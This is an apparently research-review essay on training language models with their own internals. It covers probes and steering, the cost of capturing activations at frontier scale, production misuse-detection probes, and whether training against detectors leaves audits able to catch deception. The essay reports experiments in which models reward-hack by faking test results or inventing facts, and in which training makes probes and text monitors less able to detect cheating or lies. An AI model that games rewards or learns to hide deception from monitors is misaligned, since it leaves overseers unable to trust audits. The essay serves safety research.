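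Knowledge tests can also miss excessive refusal, which output matching caused in Gemini. To catch it, Bhalla and colleagues tested harmful requests, plainly harmless ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Answers may get worse even when a model doesn't refuse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two public collections of models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Chat quality and the naturalness of the models' written reasoning deteriorated substantially across training methods. General capability correlated with how well one interpretability tool could find the flaw, so capability damage can also distort the results of an audit.

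Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. If one model solves each of 100 problems half the time, and another always solves the same 50 and never the rest, both score 50% on single attempts. With ten attempts per problem, the first model solves nearly all 100, while the second still solves 50. Wolf and colleagues' puzzle writer lost variety in a similar way.

The second model would also learn less from further reinforcement learning, since it has no successful attempts to reinforce on half the problems. This difference would appear only after further training, so a thorough comparison gives both models the same further training and measures how much each improves. The method can also make later interventions less effective. Bhalla and colleagues trained models while steering them towards refusal on the preferred answers, and afterwards the refusal vector had less effect. Recomputing the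 vector from the trained model only partly restored its effect. Steering on the rejected answers instead reduced the effect less.

Drift, meaning change in the model's predictions, on text that training should not have affected is a warning sign that takes less work to measure. Prasad and colleagues compared the predictions of the original and trained Gemma token by token. On average, the predictions moved about 75–80% as far on true claims as on false ones. This much drift on true claims shows that the training was only partly targeted, though drift isn't in itself a loss of capability.

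### When the cost is negative

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety always reduces usefulness. The assumption is weakest when the unwanted behaviour is itself a failure at the task, such as faking test results when programming or inventing facts when answering questions. Training with a method that prevents such behaviour can produce a more capable model than the same training without the method, in which case the capability cost is negative.

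Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, because it compares a model's attempts at the same problem. If all 16 attempts in Wong and colleagues' set-up cheat successfully, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about programming from them. If 15 cheat and one makes an honest attempt and fails, training reinforces cheating. If a monitor catches the cheating, the model is again rewarded for solving the problem.

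Whether this benefit is visible depends on the metric. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the flawed reward gave double weight to the number of facts, while the performance score combined detail, accuracy and writing quality. The model trained without a monitor had a performance score of 1.46, compared with 1.25 for the model trained with the best judge. The unmonitored model scored higher because it packed in invented details. Wikipedia extracts supported only 11% of its claims, compared with 32% of the monitored model's.

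Training with the judge raised accuracy by 21 percentage points over the flawed training, from 11% to 32%. Training with equal weights reached 49%, so although a monitor can recover some of the accuracy lost to a bad reward, repairing the reward recovered more. The judge read only text, and the best probe left accuracy at 11%, so this gain is not evidence in favour of using internals.

Gemma is a better example for internals. Even without the monitor, the trained policy made fewer false claims than the original. That is an improvement in capability for someone who wants reliable long answers. But the MMLU score still dropped, and a developer has to decide how much each change matters for the model's intended use. Developers can't expect the same benefit when the unwanted behaviour takes skill, such as giving accurate instructions for a dangerous procedure.

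### The evidence at frontier scale

No developer appears to have published how much capability a model loses when its internals are used throughout a frontier training run. The closest measurement is from Irpan and colleagues, who found that activation matching lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by 2.5 points. However, they applied it as an extra stage to a model that Google had already trained, and MMLU can't show whether the model got worse at hard reasoning or long tasks. There seems to be no published figure from a frontier model for probe rewards or preventative steering.

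The largest open model on which capability loss has been measured appears to be Llama-3.1-70B, in Bhalla and colleagues' work on refusals. Reward shaping worked fairly consistently across their four models, which is mildly encouraging, but they tested it on preference learning rather than long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training, and that probes for them may be harder to train. If either is true, the capability loss measured on a 4-billion-parameter model would be a poor estimate of the loss in a frontier model.

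A frontier developer can't repeat a full training run ten times, but it can save a checkpoint just before the stage where it would use the model's internals, then run that stage several times with the method and several times without. Doing the same on smaller models first would show whether the capability loss grows or shrinks with model size.

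## Fitting the method into a frontier training stack

Before a frontier developer can compare a training stage with and without a method, it needs software that reads the model's activations while the stage runs. This takes a few lines of code on a small model. It is harder on a frontier model, which runs across many processors and uses one program to generate text and another to update the weights. Engineers have tuned both programs heavily for speed.

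### Where activations appear in a training step

Take the coding model that repairs faulty programs. In a large system, one step of reinforcement learning runs roughly like this:

1. An inference engine, a program specialised in generating text quickly, writes 16 attempts at each problem.
2. The grader runs the unit tests on every attempt.
3. In many set-ups, a frozen copy of the starting model processes the finished attempts so that the software can penalise drift.
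4. The trainer, a separate program, processes the attempts with the current policy, computes the gradient and updates the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the inference engine.

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) gives an overview of matching the speeds of the generator and the trainer. Many systems let the two overlap, so the attempts come from weights a few updates old.

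A model computes activations whenever it processes text, so a developer can read them in steps 1, 3 and 4. A probe in the loss has to read them in step 4, where backpropagation happens. A probe reward usually has to be computed earlier, because the update compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. A large trainer often backpropagates through a few attempts before it starts on the next few, so it would finish with the first attempt before the probe had scored the sixteenth. The score therefore has to come from the generator, the frozen copy or an extra pass over the text.

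### Four optimisations that get in the way

Goodfire ran into the generator's side of this problem when it trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine, and how four common optimisations complicated the work.

Continuous batching merges requests as they arrive, which keeps the GPUs (the processors that run the model) busy. If attempts of 500, 40 and 1,200 tokens arrive together, the engine joins them into a single list of 1,740 tokens. The activations come out with one row per token and no boundaries between attempts. To score the 40-token attempt, the software has to use the engine's records to find its rows, 501 to 540.

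During prefill, a model processes existing text many tokens at a time. Chunked prefill splits a long text across several passes. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, a 20,000-token attempt takes three passes, and row 100 of the last pass is token 16,100 of the attempt. Unless the software counts the tokens in earlier chunks, it will attach scores to the wrong part of the attempt.

Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weights among several GPUs, eight in Goodfire's case. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs then add the parts together, which gives all eight an identical copy of the complete activations. Goodfire reads the residual stream just after this addition, so it needs no code to reassemble the pieces.

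The engine can record a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it to save the time of launching each operation separately. Because each replay runs the same operations, it is hard to capture activations for some requests and skip others. Goodfire left CUDA graphs out because they mainly speed up decoding and Goodfire only needed prefill. A reward probe might avoid the problem more easily, since it applies the same small calculation to every token and the engine could in principle include that calculation in the graph.

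### Capturing 3 billion tokens

Goodfire wanted to collect activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At the naive speed it gives, 100 tokens a second, this would take 347 days. Its modified engine processed 14,000 tokens a second on a node of eight GPUs, so ten nodes could finish in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week.

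The speed comes from the inference engine's own optimisations. Goodfire designed the capture to preserve it, so that the GPUs wouldn't have to wait for slower memory or disks. The capture runs in three stages that overlap:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a buffer reserved in its own memory and carries on with the next pass. The software also queues a small record that identifies the tokens.
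2. A separate thread on the CPU waits until that copy is complete, then moves the activations into the CPU's memory.
3. Another thread splits the batch into individual texts, works out each token's true position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The compressed activations filled about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. At Goodfire's speed, each node produces only about 150 MB a second, which a single solid-state drive can handle. For one layer, timing and record-keeping are therefore harder than managing the volume of data. Volume becomes a problem with more layers, since 60 would fill around 2,000 TB.

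A probe reward needs very little of this. If the probe runs alongside the model on the GPU, the software can discard the activations and keep only a score of perhaps four bytes per token, or 12 GB for 3 billion tokens. A developer needs something like Goodfire's pipeline to train an SAE or collect data for a probe, but not to use the finished probe.

### Probing during generation or rerunning the text

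Until recently, researchers outside the large laboratories had few tools for either job. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, even though much better open models existed. They suspect engineering barriers are part of the reason. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, say support is still worse for models spread over several GPUs than for models on one, and they provide an implementation of steering that works across several.

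*vLLM-Lens*, a free plugin for the inference engine vLLM, shows that reading activations during generation is practical at this scale. It finds the rows of a batch that belong to a given request and reads or alters only those. Under tensor parallelism, it captures activations from one GPU but applies steering on all of them, because each GPU's copy has to change in the same way. Running three lie-detection probes over 371 examples on Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-weight model, took under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs.

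In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, capturing one layer's activations for every token with the plugin made generation about 20% slower than plain vLLM. The developers ran this test on the cluster they had used to tune the plugin, so the slowdown may be larger on other systems. But the plugin moves whole activations to the CPU, and a probe that kept only its score should slow generation less.

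The alternative is to let the engine generate text as usual, then run the finished attempts through a model again. The second pass uses prefill, which is much faster per token than decoding, and this approach requires no changes to the engine.

| | Probe during generation | Rerun the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Extra passes through a model | None | One, or part of one |
| Whose activations the probe reads | The policy's, at the moment of writing | Those of any model, including a frozen copy |
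| Software to change | The inference engine, including decoding | A separate scoring service |
| Acting before the attempt is finished | Possible | Impossible |
| Main technical risk | Slower or faulty generation | Extra memory, and a queue if scoring falls behind |

Rerunning is the safer choice for a first attempt at a probe reward, because a bug in a separate scoring service can't corrupt the text the policy writes. It is also the only way to probe a frozen copy of the model that didn't generate the text. Probing during generation makes more sense when the software has to act partway through an answer, as the Gemma monitor did when it inserted corrections.

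With either design, the developer has to fit the probe on activations from the software that will later run it. Inference engines often store numbers less precisely than training software does, so the same weights and text can give slightly different activations in the two programs.

### What the extra pass costs

By the usual estimate, processing one token takes 2N operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for that token, and backpropagation takes another 4N. This estimate ignores computation that grows with the length of the text. The figures in this subsection are calculations from the estimate, not measurements.

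Generating a token takes 2N operations, and training on it takes 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. A basic reinforcement learning step therefore needs 8N operations per token.

| Method | Extra operations per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the policy during generation | Almost none | About 0% |
| Frozen copy reruns the whole text | 2N | 25% |
| Frozen copy reruns the text, stopping at a probe halfway up | N | 12.5% |
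| Probe reads a frozen copy that already runs for the drift penalty | Almost none | About 0% |
| Probe in the loss, on text the trainer already processes | Almost none | About 0% |

The probe itself adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion. Larger probes, such as those in the Gemma experiment, need more computation, but still far less than another pass through the model.

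The increase in time should be smaller than the increase in operations, because decoding uses GPUs inefficiently. Suppose generation takes 60 minutes of a 100-minute step and training takes 40. If the extra pass runs as efficiently as training, its 2N operations take a third as long as training's 6N, or about 13 minutes. A system that overlaps generation and training might avoid even this delay if the GPUs running the extra pass would otherwise be idle.

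The row about the drift penalty is based on how the algorithm works, not on a published test. If a frozen copy of the starting model already processes every attempt, a probe fitted on that copy can read its activations during that pass, without an extra one. This saving disappears if the developer trains without a drift penalty. If the developer periodically replaces the frozen copy with a more recent policy, they have to check or refit the probe each time. A language model that already grades the attempts could also supply activations, since Wolf and colleagues showed with their puzzles that a probe can work on a different model from the policy.

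Memory is often the bigger obstacle. In 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 530 billion weights needs about 1 TB, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note. A trillion-weight model needs 2 TB, which would fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 GB each before they processed any text. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If a trillion-weight model used 30 billion per token, the extra pass would need as much computation as a 30-billion-weight model, but the frozen copy would still have to hold all one trillion weights.

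A developer can reduce this memory in several ways. A copy that serves only the probe can leave out the layers above it. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory, but the developer then needs to fit the probe on the 8-bit version. If training changes only an adapter, no second copy is needed, because switching the adapter off recovers the original model. Even a full 16-bit copy adds only about an eighth to the trainer's memory, based on a common rule of thumb that the trainer uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, gradients and running averages.

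### Probes in production

Two papers from January 2026 show that frontier developers can run probes in systems that serve real users. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange.

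Much of the engineering went into making the score usable partway through an answer. The training labels covered whole exchanges, so ordinary training would have pushed the probe to give high scores to harmless openings that preceded harmful text. The researchers weighted the loss towards the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens in training. In deployment they used a running average because it requires storing only one number between tokens. A developer who wants to reward each part of a long attempt separately would face the same problem.

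*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to detect cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was getting probes to work on text unlike their training data. A simple linear probe fitted on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts. The probe averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changed the result.

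Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much, because the prompts ran up to a million tokens and their activations didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. Kramár and colleagues got similar accuracy without that cost by redesigning the probe to output the highest average over any ten-token window. The redesigned probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks, compared with about 1% for a probe trained on long prompts. Coding agents also produce very long texts in reinforcement learning, so a probe that detects cheating by averaging over an attempt could fail in the same way.

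Both systems read a frontier model's activations with acceptable overhead, which answers one of the doubts about feasibility. They are weaker evidence about training, where the weights change at every step instead of staying fixed until the next release. A mistake by a serving probe affects one exchange, but if a probe supplies the reward, the policy can learn to repeat whatever the probe misses. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on a probe.

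### How a probe goes stale

Training changes how the model turns text into activations, but a fixed probe's own weights stay where they were.

If training raises the score of every attempt by the same amount, the ranking of attempts doesn't change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start raising false alarms. *Honesty Is a Race* reports the same problem in the other direction. A reward based on the scores might still work, because reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average and the shift cancels out. But if the probe reports probabilities and the shift pushes them all close to 1, the differences between attempts disappear.

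A change in the direction that represents cheating does more harm to the probe. Suppose honest and cheating attempts have normally distributed scores whose means differ by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The probe then ranks a random cheating attempt above a random honest one 92% of the time. If training rotates the model's representation of cheating by 60 degrees and changes nothing else, only half the difference remains along the probe's direction, and the probe ranks the pair correctly 76% of the time.

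Reading a frozen copy prevents both changes, but the text still changes as the policy learns. The policy may find cheats that nobody labelled, or write much longer attempts. New text alone can break a probe, as the long prompts that defeated the simple Gemini probe show. A long run could also make the policy much more capable than its frozen copy. The copy might then fail to recognise a subtle cheat, and its activations would contain nothing for the probe to detect.

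Checking for staleness takes little compute. A developer can keep 2,000 labelled attempts of 1,000 tokens each and run them through the current policy every few hundred steps. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, each check takes under two and a half minutes on one node. A fixed set detects only changes in the weights, so the developer also needs fresh labels on the policy's latest attempts.

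Refitting the probe doesn't take much more computation. Capturing one layer for 5,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens would take about 12 minutes and 110 GB. The labels are likely to cost more. A new probe also changes the reward in the middle of the run, so a jump in the reward curve may have nothing to do with the policy. If the run restarts from a checkpoint after a crash, the software has to restore the probe that was in use when the checkpoint was saved. Attempts already in the queue may carry scores from the old probe, and comparing them with newly scored attempts would reward the wrong ones.

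### Is it a few days' work or a major rebuild?

Public estimates of the difficulty vary widely, but much of the variation comes from people talking about different methods. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda's "massive pain" refers to every way of using internals, including backpropagating through them. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just run a probe after sampling and add its score to the reward, Nanda replied that this would be "only fairly annoying rather than very annoying". He thought probing during sampling would be awkward, while rerunning the text through the model would be easier to build but add significant overhead.

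The commenter who estimated a few days' work argued that the probe uses too little memory and computation to interfere with the rest of the system. Another argument in the discussion was that ordinary reward models, which closely resemble probes, are a precedent. A team whose system can call a reward model has most of the infrastructure needed for a probe reward.

In a LessWrong discussion about whether Goodfire would sell to frontier laboratories, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, predicted that whichever techniques turn out to be good will probably require major changes to the training stack and be hard to integrate. He was explaining why such laboratories would make poor customers, and he didn't say which techniques he meant. The person he was talking to was surprised, because they had imagined reinforcement learning on a probe's score, which seemed possible within post-training. McGrath's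 essay on intentional design concentrates on splitting gradients into parts, and his prediction is easy to believe for that technique.

| Method | What has to change | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reward on finished text | A new scoring service beside the existing graders | "Fairly annoying" (Nanda); a few days (commenter) |
| Probe reward with regular refitting | Capture, labelling and fitting during the run | "Very annoying" (Nanda); "not really that bad" (commenter) |
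| Steering during reinforcement learning | The generator and the trainer, in exactly the same way | No separate estimate |
| Probe in the loss | The trainer's backward pass | Much harder than a probe reward (Nanda) |
| Splitting or editing gradients | The backward pass, plus an SAE that keeps up with the policy | Perhaps the "major modifications" McGrath had in mind |

The methods in the lower rows are harder, mostly for reasons other than computing power. If the generator adds a steering vector and the trainer doesn't, the trainer will assign the wrong probabilities to the sampled tokens and the update will be faulty. A probe in the loss adds a second gradient at a middle layer, which has to be combined with the main gradient coming back from the output. If the model's layers are spread over several machines, the two gradients start on different machines. An error in combining them might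 not crash the run, so the developer might not discover it until the finished model performed badly.

People still disagree about how much risk a probe reward adds to training. Nanda argues that training is delicate and failures are very expensive, so engineers have good reason to resist anything that complicates it and would accept a probe only for a significant gain. A third participant replied that post-training already mixes many kinds of feedback and doesn't seem so fragile. The production papers slightly support Nanda's view. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for their work on adding probes to production Gemini. The list doesn't show how long anyone spent on this, and a public service needs more testing than a training experiment, but it suggests that a working prototype is a small part of the job.

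Building a prototype that scores finished text with a fixed probe could plausibly take a few days if the system already runs a frozen copy of the model or a reward model. A few days is much less plausible for a version that a developer would trust through a long run, which would also need staleness checks, refitting and crash recovery.

The gain may also be too small to justify either. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a probe detected cheating almost perfectly during the training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. But the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt, so a simple pattern match on the answer caught it about as well. A developer should try a text check like this before changing the training stack, though it won't help with cheats that look like honest work.

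### What developers say about training on internals

According to Nanda, the current convention is that developers train on behaviour and consider it bad to train on the chain of thought, while "no one can be bothered with the internals". He works at a frontier laboratory, so his account is informed, but he was describing a norm rather than particular models.

The two production papers fit his description, because both present probes as a way to monitor a model that has already been trained. Cunningham and colleagues go a little further and suggest, as future work, feeding classifier signals into the model's sampling process or training models to resist attempts to obfuscate their output, but they don't propose training on the probe's score. Google DeepMind did train a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on its internals using activation matching, but as a research experiment.

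None of these accounts describes a released frontier model trained with a probe reward. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because labs keep most of their training recipes secret and could easily leave one probe among dozens of reward signals out of a public description.

McGrath would endorse training a frontier model with Goodfire's own methods only after finding a strong solution to what he calls the train/test issue, the loss of an independent check on the model. However, he declined to rule out frontier laboratories as customers. He said Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools, and possibly techniques with a small and bounded effect on capabilities, such as ways to reduce hallucinations.

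## Keeping an independent check on the trained model

McGrath's train/test issue is named after a common precaution in machine learning. Developers measure a model's ability on examples they kept out of training, because it can memorise the ones it learned from. Goodfire cites a plan to use interpretability as this kind of test, from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Developers would train a model by other means, then use interpretability tools to check whether it lies or secretly pursues goals of its own. If those tools have already shaped the training, it is much less clear what a clean result means.

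### The argument for a held-out detector

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Auditors need at least one good detector that played no part in training.
2. Training on internals favours whatever unwanted behaviour the training detector misses.
3. A change that defeats one interpretability tool may defeat related tools too.
4. So an interpretability audit reveals less about a model trained on its internals than it would about another model.

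*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, retells an example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. Suppose also that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones would pass a certain test. If the developer tries ideas one by one and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, and every model learns to pass it without changing in any other way, the chance falls back to 10% because passing no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones.

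The general rule is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × s/q

where s is the share of aligned models that pass and q is the share of misaligned models that pass. In MacDermott's example the odds start at 1 to 9 and s/q is 9, so a pass makes them even. If training on internals raised q from 10% to 50%, a model that passed would have only a 17% chance of being aligned.

But the training may also make more models aligned, which is the reason for doing it. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, q could rise to about 39% before a model that passed was less likely to be aligned than it would have been without the training. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* frames the decision similarly, weighing how well the training generalises against the risk of selecting for deception that is harder to detect. Nobody appears to have measured either quantity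 for a frontier model.

Researchers have observed obfuscation in experiments with both text monitors and probes, so the premise about selection has some experimental support. The dispute is mostly about how much of an audit would still work despite obfuscation.

### Training on behaviour has the same flaw

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda replies that all training optimises for an imperfect measure of what developers want. A grader that reads only the model's answers will sometimes approve bad ones, and training then reinforces them. Developers accept this risk when they train on behaviour, so he thinks a flat ban on using internals holds that method to a stricter standard than the rest of training.

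Bronson Schoen replied in the comments that the comparison misses the main point, which is to keep a held-out detector. If developers train on behaviour, an auditor can still inspect what caused it, first the chain of thought and then the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the auditor has no earlier cause left to inspect.

Nanda responded that there is more than one way to check a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, more complex probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A tool may also fail for one concept and keep working for others. He conceded that all of this might prove fragile, and said that was a reason to do the experiments.

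I would give Schoen's point more weight than Nanda does when the tool used in training detects deception, and less when it detects something harmless.

 

Nanda himself makes a similar distinction. He expects training a model to be safe to harm audits much more than training it to write code without needless error handling or to adapt to a user's language and culture. Training it not to reward hack falls in between, because this could weaken detectors for deception in general.

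Leaving internals out of training doesn't guarantee that probes keep working either. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used preference learning to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. A text classifier judged toxicity in one run, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. After training, they tested two held-out probes and two new ones fitted on the trained model.

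| Judge of toxicity in training | Toxic replies (23% before) | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes did worst on the model whose training had never involved a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer replies by their probe scores rewards it for keeping the features that probes use. The result may also be noise, since each row is a single run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. If the AUCs come from the same replies, the 0.87 is based on 11 toxic examples and has a standard error of about 0.07.

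Toxicity also stayed detectable after supervised fine-tuning with the probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. New probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. But this was a weak test of obfuscation, because the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it.

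### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire proposes answering the objection by training with one set of tools and testing with another. It suggests SAEs and similar methods for training, where the tools have to take little compute. A thorough test happens only once before release, so developers could reserve slower methods for it, such as activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. McGrath is optimistic mainly because he expects those agents to become very capable.

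Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them near a frontier run. It also points out that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so several of them could fail together on a model that violated it. McGrath therefore prefers activation oracles for testing, which can detect a wider range of representations.

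*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from the group Aether Research, tests whether detectors stay reliable when they are kept out of training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where cheating was rewarded. In each run they penalised the model using one detector, either a language model reading its text or a probe, and tracked how well the other detectors worked. Sometimes the held-out detectors got worse too, including text monitors when the model was trained against a probe, and vice versa.

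A held-out detector can go wrong in the same two ways as a stale probe. A new cut-off repairs a shift in its scores, but not a loss of separation between cheats and honest work. The researchers measured this separation as

d′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest work) / standard deviation

A d′ of 3.75 corresponds to an AUC of 0.996 and a d′ of 1.25 to about 0.81, while a d′ of zero is no better than guessing. The researchers see hints in their results that the repairable kind of decline is more common, but they are unsure how seriously to take them.

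Most detectors also declined slightly in control runs that used no detector in the reward, so a developer who skipped the control would blame the method for some damage from ordinary training. The evidence comes from one model in one environment, with few runs per condition and wide error bars. The researchers couldn't have predicted which detectors would decline together. They recommend that developers have some evidence or theory that a held-out detector will survive a given kind of training, rather than assume it will because they held it out.

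The detectors that declined tended to do so gradually, so a developer is more likely to notice a decline by checking them a few times during a run than by testing once at the end. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes the held-out detector, the detector has become part of the training. MacDermott's scheme of discarding failed models avoids this only if the developer tries a new idea each time. In his example, it would also take five or six training runs on average to get one pass, so at frontier scale a developer could realistically repeat only the final stage of training.

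### Changing how the training uses the detector

Training the model without backpropagating through the probe removes the most direct pressure on the activations. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review by Rauno Arike, cites a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues for the reinforcement learning methods that developers commonly use on language models.

One commenter on Nanda's post argued that this safeguard, which passes no gradient through the probe, might even make audits harder. Backpropagating through a probe would probably spoil only that probe, whereas the ways of evading it that a model learns through reinforcement learning might also work against other probes. The Aether experiment gives this worry some support. Its probes read a frozen copy of the model, so they must have become less effective because the text changed, which can still happen when no gradient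 passes through the probe.

Accurate detectors and strong drift penalties seem to help more. The April post summarises work from FAR.AI in which models trained with a lie detector became mostly honest (lying less than 25% of the time) if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, if the penalty for drifting from an honest starting model was high, or if the researchers used preference learning. Arike reports that Taufeeque and colleagues got honest models by raising both the drift penalty and the detector penalty. Those models passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat, so the safeguard need not reduce capability. The remaining lies are still a concern for an audit, because training has selected for lies that its detector misses.

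A developer can also act on a detector's findings without rewarding the model for a better score. If the cheating probe fires on the coding model, engineers can look at the attempt, find the flaw in the grader and fix it. The April post also suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, then training the model on a principle that rules out that whole class of behaviour. Both approaches put less pressure on the model to satisfy the detector, though they still select for this to some degree.

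In another proposal, the developer could audit the model as it was just before the training stage that used its internals, and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This works if that stage can only remove bad behaviour. It fails for the coding model, which learns to cheat during the reinforcement learning that the probe is meant to guide, so an audit of the earlier model would find no cheating.

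The developer could also stop capability training once it has used the model's internals in training. The reasoning is that a single round of selection removes the bad behaviour a detector can see, but further capability training produces new variants, and repeated selection leaves the best-hidden ones. This rule has the same difficulty with reward hacking, which arises during capability training and must be dealt with then. It suits a short final stage, such as correcting a habit of flattery, but a developer that kept updating its model would soon have to break the rule or start again from an earlier checkpoint.

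### Whether to keep refitting the probe

Nanda expects that a single replacement probe fitted after training would work, but fears that refitting the probe throughout a training run would eventually produce a model on which no probe works.

A commenter disagreed. They argued that if a model has changed its representations once in a way that a new probe could follow, it will probably change them in a similar way next time, so another refit should be no riskier than the first. Nanda replied that refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

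The commenter may be right about any single round, but the risk can still accumulate. If each refit had a 2% chance of making the concept undetectable by any probe the developer knows how to build, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 refits would be 87%. The 2% is invented, and nobody knows whether the real figure is higher or close to zero.

The benefit of retraining probes is also uncertain. Arike notes that when Taufeeque and colleagues retrained theirs periodically, the models did not become substantially more or less honest. This result comes from one environment, but if a fixed probe on a frozen copy works about as well, developers have little reason to accept the risk.

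Replacing a probe after training also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz could get these from a toxicity classifier, and Prasad and colleagues, whose probes still worked after training, could check claims against web searches. An auditor looking for secret goals has no such source, because nobody knows which of the model's answers to label. They would have to fit a probe on staged examples of deception and hope that it also works on real cases. Arike's review suggests that this is risky. Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, without any probe penalty, made general deception probes much less accurate at detecting a particular kind of cheating, while a new probe fitted on examples of that cheating still detected it. So a successful replacement probe for a known behaviour is only limited evidence that auditors could find an unknown one.

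### Byrnes's argument from compassion

Byrnes defends training on internals only for brain-like designs. He notes that people feel something when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He infers that the brain's built-in reward system responds to activity inside the person's learned model of the world. If so, evolution has already produced a kind of training on internals.

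Such a brain could avoid the discomfort by learning not to represent the friend's suffering. Byrnes thinks it mostly doesn't, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified account, desires are a function that scores a thought or plan. Reward changes this function, while beliefs are updated according to how well they predict the world, so reward creates no direct pressure to make beliefs less readable. Language models have no such division, so an update that changes what the model tends to do can also change the representations that a probe reads.

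He qualified this a few days after posting. Reward can't directly create a deceptive plan, but if the system happens to come up with one that the detector misses, reward will make the system repeat it. He also accepts that human social instincts are less reliable than the theory might suggest, since people can learn to avoid paying attention to whatever would trigger an uncomfortable reaction. He claims only that the approach isn't obviously doomed and deserves more study.

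A commenter doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. If it doesn't, the brain is not evidence that the design works, though the design might still be worth building. Others discussed using gradient routing to apply a probe's reward only to the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has weights that handle desires but not beliefs, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

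A frozen copy already provides part of the protection that Byrnes wants, but it stops learning. In his design, the beliefs would keep improving with experience, so the detector could use everything the system had learned.

### The comparison with chain of thought

Developers face a similar choice about whether to train on a model's chain of thought, and the case against doing so is stronger. People can read a chain of thought directly, and the April post argues that many dangerous plans would need long reasoning that current models can't do without writing it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to use this text as a private space where the content isn't penalised. Penalising the content would remove the reason to expect it to be candid.

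Arike argues that probes are easier to replace than chain-of-thought monitors. Developers can fit probes on different data and at different layers, hold some back, and fit new ones later. All chain-of-thought monitors read the same text, so none of them will find relevant reasoning that no longer appears there. People could never read activations, so he thinks a probe penalty takes less away from human auditors. He adds that the comparison depends on how closely the failures of probes and text monitors are linked, which the Aether results leave open.

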